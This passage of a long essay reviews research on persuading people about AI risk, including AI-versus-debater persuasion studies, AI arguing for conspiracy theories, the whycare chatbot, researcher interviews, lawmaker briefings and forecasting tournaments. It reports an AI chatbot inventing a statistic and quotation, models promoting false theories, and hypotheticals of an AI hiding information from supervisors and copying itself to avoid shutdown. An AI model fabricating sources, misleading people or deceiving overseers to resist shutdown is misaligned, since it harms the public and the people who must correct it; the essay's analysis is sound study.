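Research published in June 2026 suggests that AI's advantage over human persuaders also comes from how much it says. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which issues to argue, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They exchanged typed messages with members of the British public, who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI moved people by 4.6 points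 more.

The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The limited AI did exactly as well as the debaters, who by then had spent another eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place.

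A person can't type 37 claims in 15 minutes, but people speak faster than they type, and nobody in these experiments spoke aloud. The debaters also didn't already know the people they were trying to persuade. An existing relationship may give human explainers an advantage over a chatbot.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers asked people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the conspiracy experiments, the effect had not faded after two months. One possible reason for the difference is that people who lose faith in a particular piece of evidence seldom regain it, whereas people hear new arguments about political issues every week. AI risk is often in the news, so the effects of conversations about it may fade more like those on politics.

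### Does dialogue favour the truth?

In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford takes the hopeful view that if evidence and argument are what persuade people, persuasive machines could leave the public better informed. That depends on whether people can tell good evidence from bad during a conversation, and mostly they can't. In the experiments with debaters, the number of claims a persuader made predicted their success better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with how much of what they heard was false.

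Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for or against it. The researchers' automated check classified 91% of the theories as false. The first three experiments involved 2,724 people.

| AI model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
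|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Without an instruction to be accurate, the AI was about as effective at raising belief in conspiracy theories as at lowering it. The standard model promoted them as readily as the model without safeguards.

Instructing the AI to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a theory by about two thirds and barely changed the effect of arguing against. Part of the reason is that in 15% of the conversations the AI didn't really argue for the theory as assigned, and in many of those it argued against it. But even when it did argue for the theory, it was less persuasive than it had been without the accuracy instruction.

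A chatbot that makes only true claims could still mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context. This is known as paltering, and checking each claim separately would not detect it. For example, a chatbot could palter about AI risk by listing every time an AI system escaped its sandbox and leaving out all the tests in which nothing happened. A chatbot arguing the other side could list only the predictions about AI that failed.

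The truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. And when the AI later admitted misleading people and rebutted its own false claims, their belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started.

In a fourth experiment, with 1,272 people and newer models, participants also wrote a mock social media post about the theory and said whether they would share it. The share willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points among people who heard the case against it, and rose by no more than 9 points with any model among those who heard the case for it. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. One model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories and often argued against them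 instead, so belief fell by 14 points among people who were supposed to hear the case in favour.

Jones and colleagues also found that being right gave an AI adviser only a limited advantage. Participants answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed some of them with an adviser that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people learned whom to trust, following the adviser that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time.

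Nobody can get that kind of feedback on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. People can check some smaller claims, such as whether a survey exists, but when a conversation raises or lowers their p(doom), they have no way to tell whether they are now closer to the truth.

### A chatbot that argues for AI risk

At least one group already uses this method on AI risk. In October 2025, MikhailSamin (2025) announced a chatbot called whycare, built to explain why AI might kill everyone, in *We’ve automated x-risk-pilling people*. "X-risk-pilling" is internet slang for converting people to a belief in existential risk. He says the idea came from his own conversations with strangers, from Uber drivers to parliamentary staff. Their questions usually showed him what information they were missing, and he then gave it to them in a form they found intuitive.

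The site asks visitors for their age, profession, and questions or counterarguments. The chatbot uses the answers to shape its reply, and its makers use them to learn which arguments persuade which groups. The design fits the research fairly well, since it starts from the person's own objection and answers with a lot of information. Some users on LessWrong complained that they had asked a short question and got a wall of text.

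After a reply, the AI Safety and Governance Fund's whycare chatbot asks "How helpful was this?" on a scale from 0, "Not at all", to 10, "Completely changed my mind". The first 24 ratings had a median of 5 and an average of 4.46. The fund tells visitors that "People are convinced" and that users moved, on average, nearly halfway to a complete change of mind.

The ratings don't show that, because the question is about helpfulness and only the top of the scale refers to a change of mind. A visitor who found the reply clear but remained unconvinced could reasonably choose 5, and one person chose 0 because they already agreed. The average could be 4.46 even if nobody changed their mind. The ratings also come only from people who visited the site and chose to answer. MikhailSamin acknowledged that he was mostly concerned about selection effects, but he was optimistic that people do change their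 minds because some said so in their comments. He later reported a higher average among visitors who came through advertisements.

The organisation's 2026 appeal for funds, AIGSI × AISGF's *Preventing AI from killing everyone*, goes further and says "when both sides have a chance to present their arguments, our side wins". The chatbot presents only one side, so its ratings can't support this claim.

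### The invented figure

A user of the Effective Altruism Forum called titotal tried the chatbot, found that it made things up, and wrote, "You have basically created a lying propaganda bot." The chatbot had cited a paper for a figure of 69% and quoted from it, but the real paper contained neither the figure nor the quotation. Every link in the exchange that titotal posted was dead.

MikhailSamin replied that this was a misrepresentation. He said the site warned users that the chatbot invents links, and that the chatbot had invented a number similar to real ones rather than a falsehood that helped its case. In the same conversation, the chatbot had told titotal that surveys don't show an overwhelming majority of machine-learning researchers giving extinction a high or even moderate probability. He added that such questions came up very rarely because most conversations were about the arguments,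 not what scientists think.

He has a point about intent, and a chatbot designed purely as propaganda would hardly have volunteered what it said about the surveys. But a visitor who believes an invented figure is misinformed whether or not anyone intended it. The mistake is also consistent with Hackenburg and colleagues' results, in which the AI models they pushed hardest for facts tended to get more of them wrong. A made-up quotation is particularly damaging for an organisation that wants sceptics to take it seriously, because the sceptics most likely to check are the ones the organisation most needs to convince.

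Another forum user, Ian Turner, asked whether the method depends on being right, or whether someone could just as well automate persuading people that vaccines are dangerous. MikhailSamin answered that it does depend on being right, because the chatbot makes valid and rigorous arguments. He also said he keeps its instructions private in case someone alters them to argue for anything, true or not.

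The second answer undermines the first, because if a few changes to the instructions would let the chatbot argue for anything, its success can't be evidence that its arguments are right. The conspiracy experiments suggest he is right to worry about misuse, since the same model persuaded people both to believe conspiracy theories and to doubt them. But keeping the instructions secret offers little protection, because the researchers got that result with instructions they wrote themselves.

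Users also disagreed about whether the chatbot responds to what they say. In the LessWrong discussion of *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, someone from AI Safety Info, which runs a similar chatbot, said that language models tend either to drift into agreeing with the user or to cling to a view. When one user told whycare that building advanced AI was like playing Russian roulette with five of the six chambers loaded, and that people should stop, the chatbot kept trying to convince him that all six were loaded.

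### The experiment nobody has run

A commenter on LessWrong suggested paying participants from the recruitment site Prolific to take a survey before and after using whycare. MikhailSamin said he would look into it. Such a survey would improve on the ratings, but without a control group it would have the same weakness as Georgiadis's surveys of articles and videos.

A proper test would recruit people without telling them its subject and randomly assign them to one of five groups. One group would talk to a chatbot that argued for AI risk, and another to one that argued against it. A third would get a single message replying to their own objection, a fourth would read a good general text that took as long as the conversation, and the fifth would chat about something else. The researchers would fact-check everything the chatbots said and ask participants for their p(doom) before, immediately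 after and several months later.

The chatbot that argued against AI risk would be a test of whether the method favours one side. But if one chatbot were clearly more persuasive than the other, its case might simply be easier to make in ten minutes.

The experiment would need to be fairly large. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference is

*n* ≈ 16 × (*σ* / *d*)²

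where *n* is the number of people in each group, *σ* is the standard deviation of their changes in p(doom), and *d* is the difference the researchers want to detect. Conversation beat a persuasive text by about three points in the experiments on politics and conspiracy theories. If changes in p(doom) had a standard deviation of 15 points, which is a guess, detecting a difference that small would take about 400 people in each group, or 2,000 in all.

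Even then, the result would apply to people who are paid to stay until the end. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between receiving a message and accepting it. A sceptic who closes the page when asked for their age and profession never receives the message.

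## What happens when sceptics are spoken to in person?

Most of the evidence on the effect of people talking to sceptics about AI risk comes from four efforts: a set of interviews with researchers, a lecture, a public debate and a campaign to brief lawmakers. None had a control group, and in all but the debate, the people doing the talking also helped measure the results. Their one advantage over most of the chatbot experiments is that the conversations were about AI risk.

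### Ninety-seven researchers on Zoom

In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers by video call. Five were recommended, and according to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates chose the other 92 at random from people who had submitted papers to two of the main machine-learning conferences. Gates (2022) explains in *Risks from advanced AI* that the invitation did not mention risks from AI, to avoid biasing the sample. These researchers are therefore a better test of persuasion than an audience that has chosen to hear about extinction.

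Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and Gates put the main questions in roughly this order:

1. What excites you most about AI, and what worries you most?
2. What will the world look like in 50 years or more?
3. Will there ever be AI capable enough to do a chief executive's job, and if so, when?
4. Will highly intelligent systems fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and is this dangerous?
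5. Will such systems have a reason to avoid being shut down, and is this dangerous?

For the fourth question, Gates described an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money, and pointed out that such goals are hard to express mathematically. In Gates's example for the fifth, the same AI notices that its plans fail when people shut it down, so it starts sending its supervisors one-page memos that leave things out.

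Of the 95 researchers who gave a view on the first argument (the fourth question), 55 accepted it at some point, as did 55 of the 91 who responded to the second, about shutdown (the fifth question). These counts are generous, because a researcher who called an argument valid even once was counted as accepting it. Eighteen people both accepted and rejected the first argument during the conversation, and 15 did so with the second. Gates said in a talk that June that researchers had seemed much less willing to accept the shutdown argument, but the final counts don't support that impression.

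Some of the people who gave both answers may have changed their minds as they talked, because Gates argued back. When researchers said that people could physically stop an AI, Gates answered that it might copy itself onto the internet first. When they proposed not telling the AI that it could be shut down, Gates replied that it would probably find out. Gates also conceded points, and had some sympathy for researchers who thought it was too early to predict how future systems would fail.

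There are clearer signs that researchers changed their minds on the third question. Thirty said at some point that such capable AI would never exist, but nine of them also estimated when it might. In the four cases that Gates's team checked, the estimate came later in the conversation. Researchers who expected such AI were also more likely to accept the two arguments about danger, so it makes sense to ask about capability first.

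### What "a lasting effect" means

Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers and 82 replied. Of those, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new in their work.

That is a good result for an hour with a stranger, and it suggests at least that half of these researchers remembered the conversation and thought it had mattered. But a yes doesn't show which way someone's beliefs moved, or how far. A researcher who had never thought about AI risk, heard the argument and decided it was weak could truthfully say yes. Of those who had accepted the fourth question's argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, but these figures give little reason to treat a reported lasting effect as a sign that someone was convinced.

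People are also poor at working out what changed their beliefs. Between the interviews and the email, AI companies released several models that impressed the field, including the image generator DALL-E 2, and some researchers may have credited Gates with a change that these releases had caused. Others may have said yes out of politeness, since their interviewer was the one asking. Gates drew names at random from a long list, so the researchers who weren't drawn could have served as a comparison group if Gates had asked everyone the same questions about risk at both times.

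In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates looked for signs that a conversation would have an effect months later. The only good predictor was whether researchers said during the interview that they had changed their minds about something, which had a correlation of 0.49 with reporting a lasting effect. Agreeing with the arguments was not a good predictor. Of the 58 people with an answer to the question about changing their minds, 24 (41%) said yes, but that figure is too high for the whole group because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unmoved or frustrated. Both measures are self-reports, and some people are more willing than others to say that a conversation changed them. Seven of the 19 who had said no during the interview later reported a lasting effect.

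None of the 12 people who did something new at work had told Gates they were interested in research on making advanced AI safe, although 11 researchers who had said they were interested replied to the email. This could be luck, because if everyone had a 15% chance of acting, a group of 11 would include nobody who acted about one time in six. Still, it is a reason not to treat enthusiasm at the end of a conversation as a promise.

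In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), Gates compares the interviews to therapy, where the relationship affects how open people are, separately from how good the arguments are. Gates thinks it helped to be friendly, know the field and have a Stanford job, and expects established researchers to need more dialogue than students. This is one interviewer's judgement, and no second interviewer asked the same questions more coldly for comparison.

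### An evening at Harvard

Nate Soares discussed the book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, at Harvard in March 2026. His audience was a very different group, and many were already worried. He spoke for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

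Kestin and Soares matched the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject.

| Heard or read beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
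|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 29 | 6 | +6 |

The last row includes one person who had heard nothing at all.

People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range to calculate averages, so one step in the middle of the scale counts as 20 points. The newcomers' average rose 12 points, about as much as if nine of them had moved up one range, while the experts' average fell as much as if two of them had moved down one. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to engage with the counterarguments, but admit that the evidence for a real fall is weak. Eight of the ten experts gave the same answer as before, perhaps because they had already heard the arguments.

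With 29 people moving up and only six down, the overall rise is very unlikely to be random clicking. Its cause is harder to identify because there was no comparison group, such as people who heard Kestin interview a sceptic. Demand effects are a particular worry because the speaker and his interviewer also wrote up the results, though both men are open about most of the study's weaknesses.

People also reported their familiarity only after the event, so someone shaken by what they had just heard might have decided that they had known only a little before. That would make newcomers look easier to persuade than they were. In addition, 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If their views didn't change, the average rise among everyone who answered the first survey was about four points rather than six.

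Confidence also rose, most of all among people who had previously heard only a little about AI risk. Kestin and Soares take this as further evidence that people really changed their beliefs. It could equally be a reason for concern, since an hour's discussion shouldn't make a newcomer much more confident about a question on which specialists disagree widely.

Visitors' starting estimates of the risk didn't significantly predict who changed their estimates. Those who arrived with low estimates were apparently no less likely to change them than the others, at least among sceptics willing to spend an evening on the subject.

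### When the sceptics get half the time

Kestin raised objections at Harvard without being committed to them. At a Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, two prominent researchers, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, defended the sceptical side against Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023).

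Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* records a three-point swing against it, to 64%. The sceptics won because the debate goes to the side that gains votes.

Munk Debates (2023) reported that "only 3 percent" of the audience changed their opinions at its debate on whether AI poses a threat. But that figure is the net swing towards the sceptics, which doesn't show how many people changed their minds. The swing would have been the same if 13% of the audience had moved to the sceptics and 10% had moved the other way. The vote could also miss large changes of view. Someone might arrive thinking the chance of catastrophe is 40%, leave thinking it is 10%, and still vote that AI poses a threat.

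The Harvard and Toronto audiences differed in nearly every respect, including the year, the speakers and the question, so comparing them gives only weak evidence that the case for AI risk persuades people when one side does most of the talking but not when a good opponent replies. AI Impacts' poll lends this idea some support, since p(doom) tended to fall when readers also saw counterarguments. A fairer test would have the same speaker address two randomly chosen halves of an audience, with LeCun or someone like him replying in front of only one of them.

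### Forty-five minutes with a lawmaker

ControlAI, a campaign group, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It cares less about the probabilities lawmakers assign to the risk than about what they are willing to do in public. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports that she gave 140 introductory briefings in the UK between September 2024 and February 2026. Fourteen were for lawmakers' staff alone, and the other 126 were with members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

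García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes how she runs her meetings, which last about 45 minutes. She shows lawmakers the 2023 statement on extinction risk and lets them read the names of its signatories. She does this before saying herself that AI could cause extinction, because a lawmaker would ask why and has no reason to take her word for it. Then she says that she, too, wondered why the people building AI were worried, and explains that AI is "grown, not built" and that its developers can't easily see how it works. She describes experiments in which AI models schemed against their developers, and asks why AI should face weaker safety rules than bridges, medicines or aircraft. She also brings newspaper articles and polls to show that the public cares. ControlAI asks the lawmaker to support its campaign statement, and García Martínez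 tries to remember to ask for the name of a colleague who might be interested.

Most of the lawmakers knew little about AI beyond occasional use of a chatbot, and one staff member told García Martínez that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. When a lawmaker says "that won't happen", she asks questions until she finds the belief behind it. One lawmaker assumed that a company's board would stop any dangerous project, so she suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm.

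She advises using explanations that a lawmaker can repeat to a constituent and telling every party the same thing. She also recommends continuing to follow up, because an unanswered email usually means a busy office, and accepting an offer of coffee even when the queue is long. One lawmaker interrupted her to ask what they could do about the problem, and she has mentioned possible next steps earlier in the conversation ever since.

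She also warns that politicians are too polite to say that a meeting was a waste of time, so she prefers to judge by what they do afterwards. That is a better measure than asking people whether they found a conversation helpful, as the whycare chatbot does, but it can't show which parts of the meeting worked. García Martínez keeps about 80% of her pitch fixed and experiments with the rest, but she relies on intuition to judge the changes. Some staff and MPs told her that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". They were wrong, as more than 100 lawmakers have since signed one, but a milder statement might have attracted more.

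### What did the lawmakers sign?

The statement says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing extinction risk from AI a global priority. It also says that specialised AI brings benefits, while superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". It includes a request for the UK government to keep its promise to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

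A signature is therefore weaker evidence of belief than the campaign suggests. The sentence about extinction only reports what other people have said. The sentence about security is a real commitment, but a lawmaker might sign it while thinking superintelligence is a century away. Nobody asked the lawmakers for a probability before or after the briefing, so we don't know what they believed. At Harvard, we know what people believed but not what they did.

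By May 2025, a third of the lawmakers García Martínez had met with had signed. A later assessment by members of Torchbearer Community, including lgonza, puts the rate at about 48.5% by May 2026, with 125 signatures and more than 160 meetings. The rate may have risen because the pitch improved, or because later meetings were with people who were easier to persuade. García Martínez says that once 40 or 50 people had signed, supporters began introducing her to colleagues and more constituents were writing to their MPs.

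The two figures for May 2026 suggest that briefings didn't produce all the signatures. If 48.5% of about 160 meetings each won over one lawmaker, they produced about 78 signatures, and more than 40 came from lawmakers who signed without a meeting or before theirs began. lgonza and the co-author attribute five to ten of these to constituents' emails. Some of the other lawmakers probably signed because colleagues had, so the briefings may have contributed to those signatures indirectly, without persuading the signers in person.

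### How impressive is that?

Torchbearer Community compared ControlAI's campaign with eight others and concluded that it is among the fastest and most efficient in recent British politics. This assessment is the closest thing to an outside check on the campaign, but Torchbearer is not very independent of ControlAI. The two organisations work together, and some ControlAI staff founded Torchbearer and belong to it. ControlAI also supplied the figures for its campaign and had the chance to comment on the draft. Torchbearer discloses all this in the assessment and invites criticism.

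That is less true if we count only MPs, who have the most power. ControlAI's 125 supporters include 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 are MPs. The rates below are rough calculations from the assessment's figures.

| Campaign | Aim | MPs who signed | Months | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | AI regulation | about 46 | 16 | 2.9 |
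| Zero Hour | Climate and nature law | 192 | about 66 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | Referendum on the EU | 87 | about 12 | 7.3 |
| The Big Ask | Climate law | 412 | 42 | 9.8 |

On this measure, ControlAI matched one campaign and was much slower than the other two. But about three people did the work, and they started with no contacts in Parliament, whereas the Big Ask belonged to Friends of the Earth, which had at least 120 staff. The Big Ask's signatures were also on an early day motion, a parliamentary petition that commits an MP to very little. The other campaigns took up subjects that every MP had already heard of. Getting 46 MPs to sign a warning about superintelligence is an achievement for a group that size, though perhaps not a record.

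Some lawmakers have gone beyond signing. lgonza and a co-author report that two House of Lords debates followed, and that in March 2026 a group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that in September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to support it. Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports that the government called the bill the wrong approach. Bills of this kind very rarely become law without government support.

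ControlAI's staff have mostly persuaded people who can't pass a law by themselves. By the assessment's count, ControlAI had about one meeting with ministers about AI between late 2024 and the end of 2025, while AI companies and their allies had at least 530.

It is also hard to separate the effect of the briefings from that of other events. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, connects the bills in Britain and the United States with growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control. García Martínez herself mentions deepfakes and the speed of AI development as reasons lawmakers became more interested. ControlAI could find out how much its meetings contribute by randomly choosing half of the lawmakers it hasn't yet approached, inviting them this year and the rest next year, and comparing what the two halves say in Parliament before the second half is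 invited.

### Listening first

García Martínez and Gates both think the relationship matters as well as the argument. Political scientists have tested deep canvassing, a method that takes this idea much further. A campaigner talks to a voter on the doorstep, listens without judging, asks about the voter's experiences and shares some in return.

*Science* retracted a famous 2014 study of doorstep conversations about same-sex marriage after David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and a colleague found signs that the data weren't real. Broockman and Kalla then ran their own experiment, published in 2016. In South Florida, 56 canvassers spoke to 501 voters for about ten minutes, either about transgender people or, in the control group, about recycling. In the conversations about transgender people, canvassers asked voters to remember a time when someone had judged them for being different, and to consider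 whether transgender people might feel the same way. These conversations reduced prejudice for at least three months.

In three further experiments, published in 2020, 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters. In one of these, conversations about unauthorised immigrants had no detectable effect when they relied on arguments alone. Otherwise identical conversations that included an exchange of personal stories made voters less hostile to these immigrants for at least four months. The effect was small, at 0.08 standard deviations, which would move an average person past about three in every hundred others.

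This looks like the opposite of the chatbot experiments, where most of the persuasion came from facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI told to use deep canvassing persuaded people less than one simply told to persuade. Part of the reason may be that an AI has no experiences of its own to share. The topics also differ, since prejudice is largely a feeling about a group of people and a conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened. A person's p(doom) is more like a factual claim, so evidence should matter more than stories. How much someone worries about AI, or how high they rank it among political problems, may be more like a feeling.

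Nobody appears to have published an experiment on deep canvassing about AI risk. One difficulty is finding a relevant experience to discuss, since most people have felt judged at some time but nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe. Ruth, the teacher invented for the earlier examples, could ask Owen whether a lift he had passed as safe had ever surprised him. He might describe one that stopped between floors with a hospital patient inside, and she might describe how her satnav once sent her into a river. They would probably trust each other more afterwards, and Owen might become warier of machines in general. But neither story would address his doubt about whether an AI company had told the truth about its agent.

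## Do informed opponents come to agree after long debate?

Most of the conversations researchers have measured, from chatbot exchanges to briefings in Parliament, lasted less than an hour, which may be too short for people to take in an argument as complicated as the one for AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has twice brought together people who disagreed about AI and given them weeks or months to argue. Both times, the participants ended up almost as far apart as they began.

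### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded people for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so a persuasive but misleading argument should earn its writer nothing. Nobody can check a prediction about 2100 in time to pay a prize for it, so on distant questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say.

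*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion didn't materially change the views of either AI experts or superforecasters. The median AI expert thought there was a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, compared with 2.13% for the median superforecaster. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. For extinction, the figures were 3% and 0.38%.

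Critics had several explanations. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants, perhaps including some of the AI experts, had barely encountered the arguments for extinction risk before. One participant hadn't noticed anyone with much machine learning expertise, and another said his teammates wrote to each other less and less over the months.

### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

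The institute tested these explanations in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what would settle the disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their reasons well. Nine of these sceptics were superforecasters. The other 11 were worried about AI, and most were safety researchers or generalists who knew the field. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the work on AI safety, paid for the project and recommended many of the worried participants.

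The sceptics first read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders. Everyone then argued on a private forum and had a one-to-one video call with an opponent every two weeks, usually moderated. On the calls, each person had to summarise the other's view before they looked for cruxes together. Most of the sceptics also attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

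The table gives their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were talking about regulation. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, possibly from the discussions. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one more sceptic's estimate rose only because the original answer contained a typing error.

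"Existential catastrophe" here meant only extinction, or a collapse that left humanity with under a million people or a tiny economy for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live permanently under the control of AI wouldn't count, so these figures aren't comparable with those from the Harvard talk. A reader who commented on the institute's summary otherwise agreed with the worried group, but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. But a broader definition would probably have narrowed the gap only a little. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still 1% and 32%.

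### Did they understand each other?

At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The worried participants said that sceptics thought extinction would require many unlikely steps, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theory. The sceptics gave much the same reasons for their own view. They could also reproduce the worried group's case, including instrumental convergence, the difficulty of giving AI the right goals, and the commercial pressure on companies to be careless.

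The researchers call this strong evidence that misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement in their conclusion, but moderate evidence elsewhere in the report. Moderate seems about right, because they judged for themselves how well the summaries matched and didn't ask participants whether the other side had understood them, though some volunteered that it hadn't.

This result is still a problem for the idea, raised by Field's survey, that sceptics would worry if they knew the literature. These sceptics had spent two working weeks on it and could state the case for concern, but their median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points. However, they were an unusually stubborn group by design. The institute chose them for their low estimates in a tournament where other people had every incentive to persuade them, so sceptics who had been easier to persuade were less likely to be invited.

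Long debate sometimes changes people's minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scientists who had worked with opponents in their own fields. About 34% said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Few had abandoned their original theory. But those scientists could often run a study together, whereas the people arguing about AI had little new evidence to share.

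### The same fears on different dates

The two groups agreed about more than their headline figures show. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes that AI might cause over the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

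| When one of these outcomes happens | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

These are medians of separate answers, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%. The sceptics put the chance of something terrible by 3023 at about 30% and the worried group put it at 40%, but the sceptics expected it much later. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

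I would give little weight to the agreement about the year 3023, because nobody has a track record of forecasting that far ahead. The two groups may also have had different disasters in mind, since the list ranges from misuse that makes people miserable to machines that kill everyone. The sceptics' reasons for expecting such a long delay are more useful to someone explaining AI risk. They thought that some important tasks would still need people, that machines would be slow to gain physical abilities, and that society might decide not to use powerful AI widely. They gave this last possibility about a 20% chance, compared with 4% from the worried group. Telling them that AI will soon be very capable wouldn't address any of these reasons.

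They weren't complacent, either. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

### Which claim needs the evidence?

Rosenberg and colleagues also traced the disagreement to habits of thought that have little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They listed the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied their probabilities to get a small number. The worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when a cleverer species arrived. They multiplied the probabilities of the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive, much as Cappelen and colleagues do with their four survival stories.

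Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while worried participants thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely beside something much cleverer than they are.

The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments as a way of predicting anything. A better one is unlikely to persuade someone who holds that view, but a demonstration might. Rosenberg and colleagues don't know why people differ in this way. They mention professional training, personality and social incentives as possible reasons, but didn't test them.

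### How to score a crux

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. For the most promising, each participant estimated how likely the event was and what their p(doom) would be if it happened. A crux scored well if it was expected to change beliefs a lot, so the event had to be reasonably likely as well as important.

In an invented example, two people estimate the chance that an AI model copies itself onto another company's computers by 2030. A sceptic who puts the risk from AI at 0.1% thinks this has a 10% chance of happening, and would raise their risk estimate to 0.7% if it did. A worried person who puts the risk at 20% thinks it has a 40% chance of happening, and would raise their estimate to 32%.

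Their answers also determine what their estimates should be if the event doesn't happen, because today's estimate has to equal the average of the two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is. The worried person's estimate should then fall from 20% to 12%, since 40% × 32% + 60% × 12% = 20%.

| | Sceptic | Worried person | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.1% | 20% | 19.9 |
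| If it happens | 0.7% | 32% | 31.3 |
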